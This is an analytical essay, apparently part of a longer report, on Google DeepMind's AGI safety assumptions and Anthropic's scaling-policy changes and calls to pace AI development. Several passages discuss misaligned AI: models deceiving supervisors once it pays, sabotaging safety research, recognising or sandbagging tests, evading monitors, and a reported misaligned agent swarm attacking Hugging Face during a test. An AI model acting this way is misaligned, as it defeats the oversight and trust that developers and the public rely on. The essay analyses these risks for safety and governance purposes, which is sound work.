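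The uncertainty about dates is easier to defend. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers estimated an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the estimate was 2047. Google still cited the possibility of highly capable AI by 2030 in its responsibility report in early 2026, according to PC Gamer's *'There is no finish line in responsible AI'*.

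thezvi pointed out a sixth assumption elsewhere in the paper, that dangerous capabilities will appear in frontier models built by a few large developers. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that it might fail. If danger came from combining several components, each easy to copy, then putting safeguards on one of them would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without them.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" argued that the benefits of building AGI outweighed the risks if developers took suitable precautions. It said that never building AGI would be an easy way to prevent harm from it, but would mean giving up enormous benefits in health, education and science. The paper gave detailed reasons to expect these benefits but no estimate of the risks, so it only asserted that the benefits were greater.

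### What approximate continuity means

Approximate continuity is the assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, however fast they grow in calendar time. The assumption would still hold if AI systems did ten years' worth of human research in a month and capabilities improved as much as they normally would over those ten years, although everyone outside the company would experience a leap.

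Shah and colleagues thought developers could cope with some sudden improvements, under three conditions.

1. They are not too large. A model does not go from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step.
2. They are not too frequent. Surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
3. They are not too general. The improvement affects one narrow ability, so the model's other weaknesses still prevent it from completing most real tasks.

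These conditions are sensible but not quantified. thezvi asked what would count as too large, too frequent or too general, and how heavily the plan relied on the answer.

The condition about size also assumes that reliability matters as much as Shah and colleagues thought. They reasoned that severe harm requires complex plans, which an unreliable model cannot carry out. But an attacker can often try again. A hypothetical model that succeeds in 20 percent of attempts would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time. A jump from 0 to 20 percent could therefore be dangerous where failed attempts go unnoticed and do little to set the attacker back.

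Developers need to know AI's current abilities to extrapolate from them, which is why Shah and colleagues valued iterative deployment. They asserted, without giving an example, that users would find abilities the company had missed. This is plausible, but users can only find an ability after the company has released it, so their discoveries help most when the ability is still weak.

Albanie was more positive about release than the paper was. Filan suggested that releasing models does more than anything else to prepare society for AGI, because people see what AI can do and decide how worried to be. Albanie agreed that it was one of the most effective ways, mentioned trade-offs, and called it "perhaps a positive side effect". OpenAI had made that benefit central to its case for gradual release in 2023.

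### Four arguments for continuity

**Large jumps are rare in technology generally.** Thousands of researchers are trying to improve AI by working on many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one improvement can substitute for another, good and bad luck on different problems partly cancel out. Grace and colleagues (2021) searched the history of technology for sudden leaps in things people were trying to improve. They found several leaps of more than a century's progress at the earlier rate, but only after a wide search. Grace concluded that the chance of such a leap in AI was fairly low.

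Luck cancels out only if progress on different problems is mostly independent. Suppose there are 25 independent lines of research, and each year progress on each one is typically 50 percent above or below its average. Their combined progress would typically vary by only 10 percent. If one idea sped up all 25 together, the total would vary by 50 percent. Shah and colleagues supported their first assumption by arguing that general methods, which improve many abilities at once, have repeatedly beaten specialised ones. That makes independence less likely. They accepted that a new training technique could cause a jump but thought it improbable.

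**General capabilities have been fairly predictable.** Owen (2024) found that researchers could predict scores on two broad benchmarks after a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted average error across 17 tasks to within 1 point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models on eight benchmarks. The main factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold.

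An error of 20 points is large for safety purposes, because a model that a developer expects to score 50 percent might score 70. Gadre and colleagues' result is much more precise, but it is an average, and averages can hide changes in individual abilities. If one task out of 100 jumps from 0 to 90 percent, the average rises by only 0.9 points. Shah and colleagues would reply that a jump in one ability is tolerable because the model is still limited by its other abilities. This is true of a task that requires many abilities, but less so if the model already has the others it needs.

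**Models almost never go from guessing to mastery in one step.** Researchers call abilities "emergent" when they are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. In most reported cases, scores jumped by no more than 50 points. Shah and colleagues looked for models that had gone from chance to above 90 percent in one step and found only a few. GPT-3 did it on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 did it on a test that its designers had deliberately made awkward for language models. Each step involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in computing power, so scores may have risen gradually in between.

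Some jumps also result from how researchers score the test. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that most apparent cases of emergence in a large collection of tasks involved multiple-choice questions or required an exactly correct answer. Such scoring can make smooth improvement look like a sudden rise, as in the 50-step cyberattack example. When researchers gave credit for close answers, progress looked smoother.

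Shah and colleagues took little comfort from this. They wrote that people usually care about whether a model completes the task. A bank, for example, cares whether an attacker gets in, not how close the attacker came. They added that people may learn which more gradual measure to watch only after the jump.

**Specific reasons to expect future jumps are weak.** Shah and colleagues found the threshold effect most convincing, in which models could suddenly gain many abilities once they can reason coherently enough. Their example was that asking a model to reason step by step helps only above a certain model size, but the benefit then increases smoothly with size. They added that other technologies also have thresholds but rarely advance in jumps. This reply relies on the historical evidence again, so it adds little for anyone who doubts that AI resembles other technologies.

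thezvi called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He accepted that historical base rates counted for something, but he expected more jumps, especially once AI speeds up AI research. He also argued that a model's behaviour can change abruptly while its capabilities improve smoothly, because a strategy such as deceiving its supervisors becomes worthwhile only once it is likely to succeed. None of the benchmark studies measured this. They support continuity in what models can do better than continuity in what models will choose to do.

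The paper adds another caveat about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. Most studies of emergence compare models of different sizes using the same prompts and tools. But better tools can improve a model already in use, and they cost little compared with training a new one. Shah and colleagues warned that if someone outside the company found such an improvement, users could suddenly gain access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

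### When growth runs away

Shah and colleagues took the possibility of AI speeding up its own development seriously, and used a simple model to explain when it would run away. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the amount of research. The model is

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra research helps, β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. That makes I proportional to A, and the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β).

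If r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, but if r is below 1, each one makes the next come more slowly even though AI is doing the work.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 0.83, the second doubling takes 13.5 months and the third takes 15.2. If r is 1.2, the second and third doublings take 10.4 and 9.1 months, and the times keep shrinking by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months. No real system can do that, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration.

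Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated r for several kinds of software. The best data came from computer chess, where they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.54 to 1.12, which includes 1. In other fields, such as computer vision, the data were poorer and the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues concluded that runaway growth was plausible, and these estimates don't support a much stronger conclusion.

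The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which makes growth look too fast, and the addition of new computers, which makes growth look too slow. Other evidence is just as divided. The economist Acemoglu expected AI to add no more than 0.9 percent to US output over ten years, while a model by Davidson gave a median of three years between AI that could automate 20 percent of human cognitive work and AI that could automate nearly all of it.

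### How many months of warning

If capabilities grow continuously, developers should see a danger several steps before it becomes severe. How long those steps take depends on the speed of progress. METR estimates this speed by tracking models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

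Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks of a certain length, and developers notice the first sign when it can complete tasks one-eighth as long. The task length must then double three times before the model becomes dangerous. This gives developers 21 months of notice if the length doubles every 7 months, 12 months if it doubles every 4 months, and about 9 months if it doubles every 89 days. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each of the next takes half as long as the one before, they get 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 months.

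Nine months might be enough for a developer, since OpenAI showed in 2026 that it could pause training quickly, though a pause only begins to fix a problem. It is very little time for a legislature. People who rely on public releases to learn about models get less notice than the developer. If a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, these people have six months instead of nine.

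Developers may also miss the sign, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. If the dangerous task would take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours, the sign appears at 20 hours, which is above that limit.

Albanie admired METR's work but described another problem. METR's tasks need little background knowledge, whereas people at work spend a long time getting to know a project. A model could absorb that information almost at once if companies gave it access. Its usefulness on real tasks might then increase sharply without new training, leaving less warning time than expected.

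### Continuity in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier Epoch publication, put the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly double the rate before then. Progress on this index therefore sped up in 2024 but has been steady since, as Google DeepMind would have hoped.

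ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, looks very different. It tests AI on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

Both results can be consistent with approximate continuity. ARC-AGI-3 tests a fairly narrow set of abilities, and a large improvement there produced no visible jump in the general index. The score also passed through 30 percent, so no one observed a direct jump from very low to very high performance. But a developer who used the March results to plan for the next few years would have had to revise the plan by July.

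On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with different software managing what the model kept in view. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair comparison with other models, but the 37-point difference shows why Shah and colleagues worried about elicitation. Anyone who tested the model only with the standard software would have badly underestimated what it could do.

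None of this directly tests their assumption, because Epoch and the ARC Prize Foundation publish scores by date and the assumption concerns inputs. To check it, an outsider would need to know how much computing power, data and research effort went into each model, which developers mostly keep secret. Shah and colleagues also lacked this information, so they had to use Epoch's estimates of the computing power OpenAI used to judge whether GPT-4's leap was too sudden.

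Research effort will be the hardest input to measure once AI does much of the work. A defender of approximate continuity could then explain almost any jump in capabilities by saying that research effort must have jumped too. Google DeepMind could make its claim much easier to test by publishing a model's inputs and predicted abilities before training it, and the results afterward.

### Who would fix the problems

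Filan asked how anyone could learn from one model before the next arrived if progress became very fast. Researchers need time to run an experiment, understand the result and develop a fix, and they don't get more time just because progress is smooth relative to research effort.

Albanie answered that developers would measure how good their models were at research and keep checking whether their safeguards would hold for the next stretch of progress. These checks would become more and more frequent. Filan imagined having to find new safeguards every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI would have to do much of that work, calling this "a fairly foundational component" of the plan when progress is fast. If developers could not make a convincing case that continuing was safe, they would have to stop.

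Shah and colleagues offered some support for relying on AI. AI can help program experiments, create datasets and train the models that score other models' answers. Safety and capability researchers both do this work, so AI should speed them up at similar rates. This argument is reasonable for the near future, but Shah and colleagues admitted that AI might later help capability research more, in which case safety would need extra investment. They left for future work the question of how to provide it.

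Speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research might still not be enough. As an invented example, suppose a danger will arrive in 18 months, safety researchers need 12 months to find a fix, and people need another month to check and approve it. The fix is ready five months before the danger arrives. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the danger arrives in 1.8 months and researchers find the fix in 1.2. But if people still need a month to check and approve it, the fix isn't ready until 2.2 months, after the danger has arrived.

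Without the human check, people would have to trust the AI. Shah and colleagues described bootstrapping, in which a well-aligned AI helps to align its more capable successor. This works only if the first AI is aligned. They also planned to monitor models and limit what they can access, so that even a misaligned one could not do severe harm. But they acknowledged that these measures cannot make a misaligned AI do its best at safety research, and that people may struggle to tell when it has sabotaged the work.

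thezvi doubted that people could supervise AI much more capable than themselves, even with AI assistance. He proposed a test that researchers could run now: ask people who cannot program to judge AI-written code with the help of other AI systems. If they do badly, the plan has a problem. Such a test would give developers better evidence than the fact that AI already helps with research.

Albanie described the circumstances in which progress would have to halt, but not who at Google would decide or what would happen afterwards. thezvi compared halting to pressing a big red button, and wanted the company to settle in advance who could press it. He expected strong pressure not to press it, since a model that needs stopping is probably also very valuable.

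### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has turned part of the plan into rules. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards, and the company tests for early warning signs of these levels. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company cannot release a model widely until an internal body approves a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. This body can therefore block a release, although its members work for Google.

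Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. In an update quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the company wrote that "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk" when models are very good at AI research, and it extended its approach to cover those deployments. The extension is important because a rule that applied only at release would come too late for a model already speeding up AI research inside the company.

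Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, explains that reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the risk becomes critical. The tracked levels cover areas including misalignment and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-funded criminals or other groups outside government.

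A tracked level is the kind of early sign that the warning-time calculation assumes. How much warning it gives depends on how far below the critical level it is. If only one doubling separates them, the company gets 3 to 7 months at the rates METR has measured. The company also needs accurate test results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the model announced in September 2026, covers both tracked and critical levels and includes a section on whether the model recognises tests or deliberately does badly on them.

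Google restricted access to Argon at first. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that introducing such advanced capabilities safely required a gradual approach, as the Slovenian news report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* recounts. The company was following its own 2025 paper, which had listed restricting dangerous models to vetted users as a precaution against misuse.

### Rivals

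Shah and colleagues warned that competition could lead to a "race to the bottom on safety", and that restraint by careful developers might achieve little if a careless one raced ahead. For misuse, their reason was that an attacker who cannot get help from a well-protected model can switch to another company's. By this reasoning, Google DeepMind's safeguards are only as useful as those on the least protected model of similar ability.

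After explaining the problem, the paper sets it aside as a structural risk, a category for harms that arise from the interaction of many people, companies or AI systems. It treats these risks as outside the scope of a technical paper. thezvi thought this was fair, since Google cannot govern the world and had at least named the problem. But Albanie's plan for very fast progress depends on being able to stop, which is hardest when rivals might continue. The paper argues that competition weakens safety but does not address what Google DeepMind would do if it stopped and others did not.

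In their accompanying post, Dragan and colleagues called a coordinated international approach to governance "critical" but proposed no mechanism. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, a standards body within the US government that would test frontier models (thezvi, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Business Standard, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*). Hassabis suggested that submission could later become mandatory and that the body should update its tests every quarter.

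Making the tests mandatory would address the race to the bottom directly, because a company could no longer gain an advantage by skipping them. Nate Soares objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do if the tests showed that a model was dangerous. The timing is also a weakness, because a review 30 days before release examines a model that the company has already built and may have been using for months, including to develop the next one.

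## Anthropic's scaling policy and its call to slow down, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop if it had reason to, even if its rivals carried on. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world may be less safe if a careful company stops alone. By September its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down together.

### A promise to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put the next set in place before a model needed it. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version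 2.2* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

One threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. A model that reaches it needs ASL-3 protections, which include filters against dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. The policy therefore had a trigger and a required response, which Altman's 2023 promise to change OpenAI's plans lacked. It also put one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out.

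The policy still depended on warning time, because a model must not pass a threshold between rounds of tests. The first version therefore included a sixfold buffer, meant to give warning while models were still well short of the dangerous level. In a log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and it conceded that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic did not argue for this assumption, though Google DeepMind later defended a similar one at length.

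Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing such small lapses. But it addressed the late tests partly by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended rules that companies expect to revise. He compared them to an early version of a product, which a company tries out and improves as it notices problems. He thought research good enough to justify polished rules could take decades, and that AI was moving too fast to wait for it. Applying the logic of iterative deployment to safety rules in this way is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has dropped a rule because it was badly designed or because it had become expensive.

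Anthropic also wanted its policy to be "exportable" and hoped other companies would draw on it. It gave no reason to expect them to copy the demanding part, the promise to pause, so its original assumption about competitors was unsupported.

### What replaced the promise

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote its whole scaling policy.

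Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company would do regardless of what others do from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differed most from its own commitments on AI that could automate research. It recommended that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including the developer's own chief executive and attackers backed by the most powerful states, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promised ambitious security projects, central records of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and published reports. It expected to lead the industry in reducing risk, but said it could not guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

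Two kinds of document took over much of the old promise's role. Frontier Safety Roadmaps list goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the remaining danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports. If Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, must also approve the report. An outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

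Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. An appendix gives the conditions under which Anthropic would still delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
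| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These conditions don't cover the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. In that situation, Anthropic makes no promise to delay, even if it can't show that its own model is safe. Nor does it promise to delay when it is uncertain about other companies, because both promises in version 3.0 require clear or strong evidence about them. "Core views on AI safety", by contrast, had said that Anthropic should assume the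 worst unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

The second condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If four competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be 41 percent.

These conditions may soon matter. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The policy's threshold instead compares progress with 2018 to 2024, but METR's finding suggests that the threshold is not far off.

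Anthropic has since made smaller changes. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 let the trustees request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

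### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic reasoned in version 3.0 that the danger depends on what all developers do together. If one pauses to improve its safeguards and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

This claim counts as argued because it describes a mechanism that might not work. Anthropic only asserted that the situation was likely enough to prepare for, and acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave no example of a company that had lost influence by pausing and did not estimate how long a pause would have to last to cause such a loss.

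*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the change, predicted that some people would be upset. It pointed out that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But it acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

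One critic replied in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change was "massive", because Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional. The critic argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others made equivalent promises, it could have said so. The critic is right about how most people would have read the old policy, since "a public commitment not to train or deploy" is hard to read as an offer that depends on what OpenAI does.

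This argument was mostly about honesty. Anthropic could have misled people in 2023 and still be right in 2026 that pausing alone is harmful. A better objection is that a promise to pause even if rivals didn't was supposed to influence them. A company that promises to be careful only if everyone else is careful puts less pressure on its rivals, and if every company adopts the same rule, each can wait for the others. Neither version 3.0 nor its critics offered evidence about how strong this pressure had been.

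The incentives Anthropic described are real enough. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that each week a company holds back gives rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to be first to slow down. OpenAI had already allowed for this with its 2025 clause on rivals. These incentives explain why companies avoid pausing, but they don't show whether a pause would harm the world.

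### What a pause would cost

How much a developer loses by pausing depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Epoch AI found that the lead on its Capabilities Index changed hands repeatedly between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

If a company takes the lead and then pauses for t weeks while its rivals continue, its chance of still leading at the end is 0.5^(t/7). This uses the median lead of seven weeks and assumes that the chance of losing the lead is the same every week. The company also gives up roughly 16 × t/52 points of progress, because the best score on the index has been rising by about 16 points a year.

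| Length of pause | Multiple of median tenure | Chance of still leading | Progress given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.3 | 82 percent | 0.6 points |
| 6 weeks | 0.9 | 55 percent | 1.8 points |
| 6 months | 3.7 | 8 percent | 8 points |

A two-week delay would do the company little harm. Over six months, the lead would change hands two or three times on average. Eight points is about half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

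Tenure is only a rough guide to the size of a lead, because it measures how long a company stays first, not how far ahead it is. If two companies took turns releasing a model one point better than the other's, they would constantly swap the lead, but neither would be more than about three weeks of progress ahead. A company could also stay first for months by a tiny margin because its rivals released nothing. The index also covers only models that Epoch can test, which may not be the best ones a company has.

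The assumption that a paused company stands still is also crude and could mislead in either direction. The seven-week figure comes from leaders who were free to release something better, so a company that paused might lose its place sooner than the table shows. But a company that delays one training run can continue its other research, so it would give up less progress.

When Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, he estimated that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial". By his figures, a six-week delay would use up a good part of a typical lead over an American rival, and a six-month delay would use up all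 of it and perhaps the lead over China as well.

Anthropic's argument is fairly strong against a six-month pause but weak against a two-week one, a distinction missing from version 3.0. Even with the longer pause, the company would lose only first place. It would have to fall much further behind to lose the ability to do useful safety research, and Anthropic has not shown that this would happen.

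### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

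In their letter, the employees asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, thought the letter assumed that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They were uncertain about these assumptions but favoured preparing the option now, through policies that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

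### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

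He supported his claim about acceleration with accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR later reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. He presented the forecast of 6 to 12 months as a worry and gave no calculation to support it.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
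2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step addresses an obstacle to the other two, because a company that can't check whether its rivals have slowed down has little reason to slow down itself. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. None of the four founding documents is as concrete about how rivals might come to trust one another. But the presence of evaluators doesn't in itself slow development, so this step slows Anthropic far less than the others would.

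### How others replied

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026.

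Musk's version would widen the gap between the models companies have internally and those the public can use, whereas Amodei wanted to slow the models' improvement. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's full plan.

Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. That interpretation was easy to draw because Amodei also wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes.

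### Does slowing down fit the earlier case?

Anthropic had argued that it should work at the frontier because safety researchers need the most capable models and powerful AI is coming anyway. A slowdown by every leading developer is compatible with the first reason, because researchers would keep their models and have longer to study them. It also follows from the reasoning in version 3.0 of its scaling policy that if pausing alone is harmful because others carry on, the remedy is to get them to pause too.

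Amodei said he hadn't asked for a slowdown earlier because he thought the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense" when nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so he compared studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

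This is quite a good argument. It resembles the case Alexander constructed on OpenAI's behalf for going fast early and slowing down later. Alexander doubted that case because it depended on a company keeping its lead. Amodei answers that no company needs a lead if they all slow down together.

Soares would dispute the part about bacteria, since he thought there was plenty of work to do on the models of 2023. Either way, Amodei's present view weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for building the next model. If researchers can learn almost endlessly from today's models, they don't need a stronger one soon to keep learning.

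Amodei's biggest revision was to the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. He now treated the speed of progress as something companies could choose together. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field", a point "Core views on AI safety" had left out. He still believed that Anthropic's record justified its strategy, but he didn't estimate how much the company had sped up the field.

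### From an appeal to a draft law

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and control of the overall pace. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block the release of a dangerous model, or its training and internal use. Covering internal use is important because a company could otherwise follow a limit on pace in its public releases but exceed it internally.

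Amodei suggested that the law should initially require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a stronger one. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic would, for the time being, experiment with a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he suggested. A company worried about its competitors might well behave this way, and the difference gives some idea of how much competition reduces caution.

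Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei hadn't explained why he thought AI could be built safely, or why he would notice if it couldn't. Mowshowitz also asked whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Only the first of Amodei's reasons depends on competitors, so if he would refuse even then, his case rests on the benefits and on his belief that safe AI is possible, which he asserted without argument.

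Representative Greg Casar said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

In May, Anthropic aimed for policy proposals that would not slow AI in democracies relative to autocracies. In October, it added a goal that by 15 January 2027 it would either publish options for governments to control the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided not to.

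### Have rivals followed?

The strongest evidence that other developers have followed Anthropic is in their written policies. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and says the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But a company can copy the thresholds and tests without promising to stop regardless of what competitors do, as OpenAI's clause on rivals shows. Anthropic itself has now dropped that promise.

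Amodei described how he thinks imitation works. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This gives his "race to the top" claim a supporting argument, but the evidence is his own recollection, and he named no practice that had spread this way. Zvi liked the mechanism but worried that candidates might cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. Amodei added in a footnote that a company doesn't have to be in the lead for this to work, though it helps. That suggests losing first place would matter less than version 3.0 implied.

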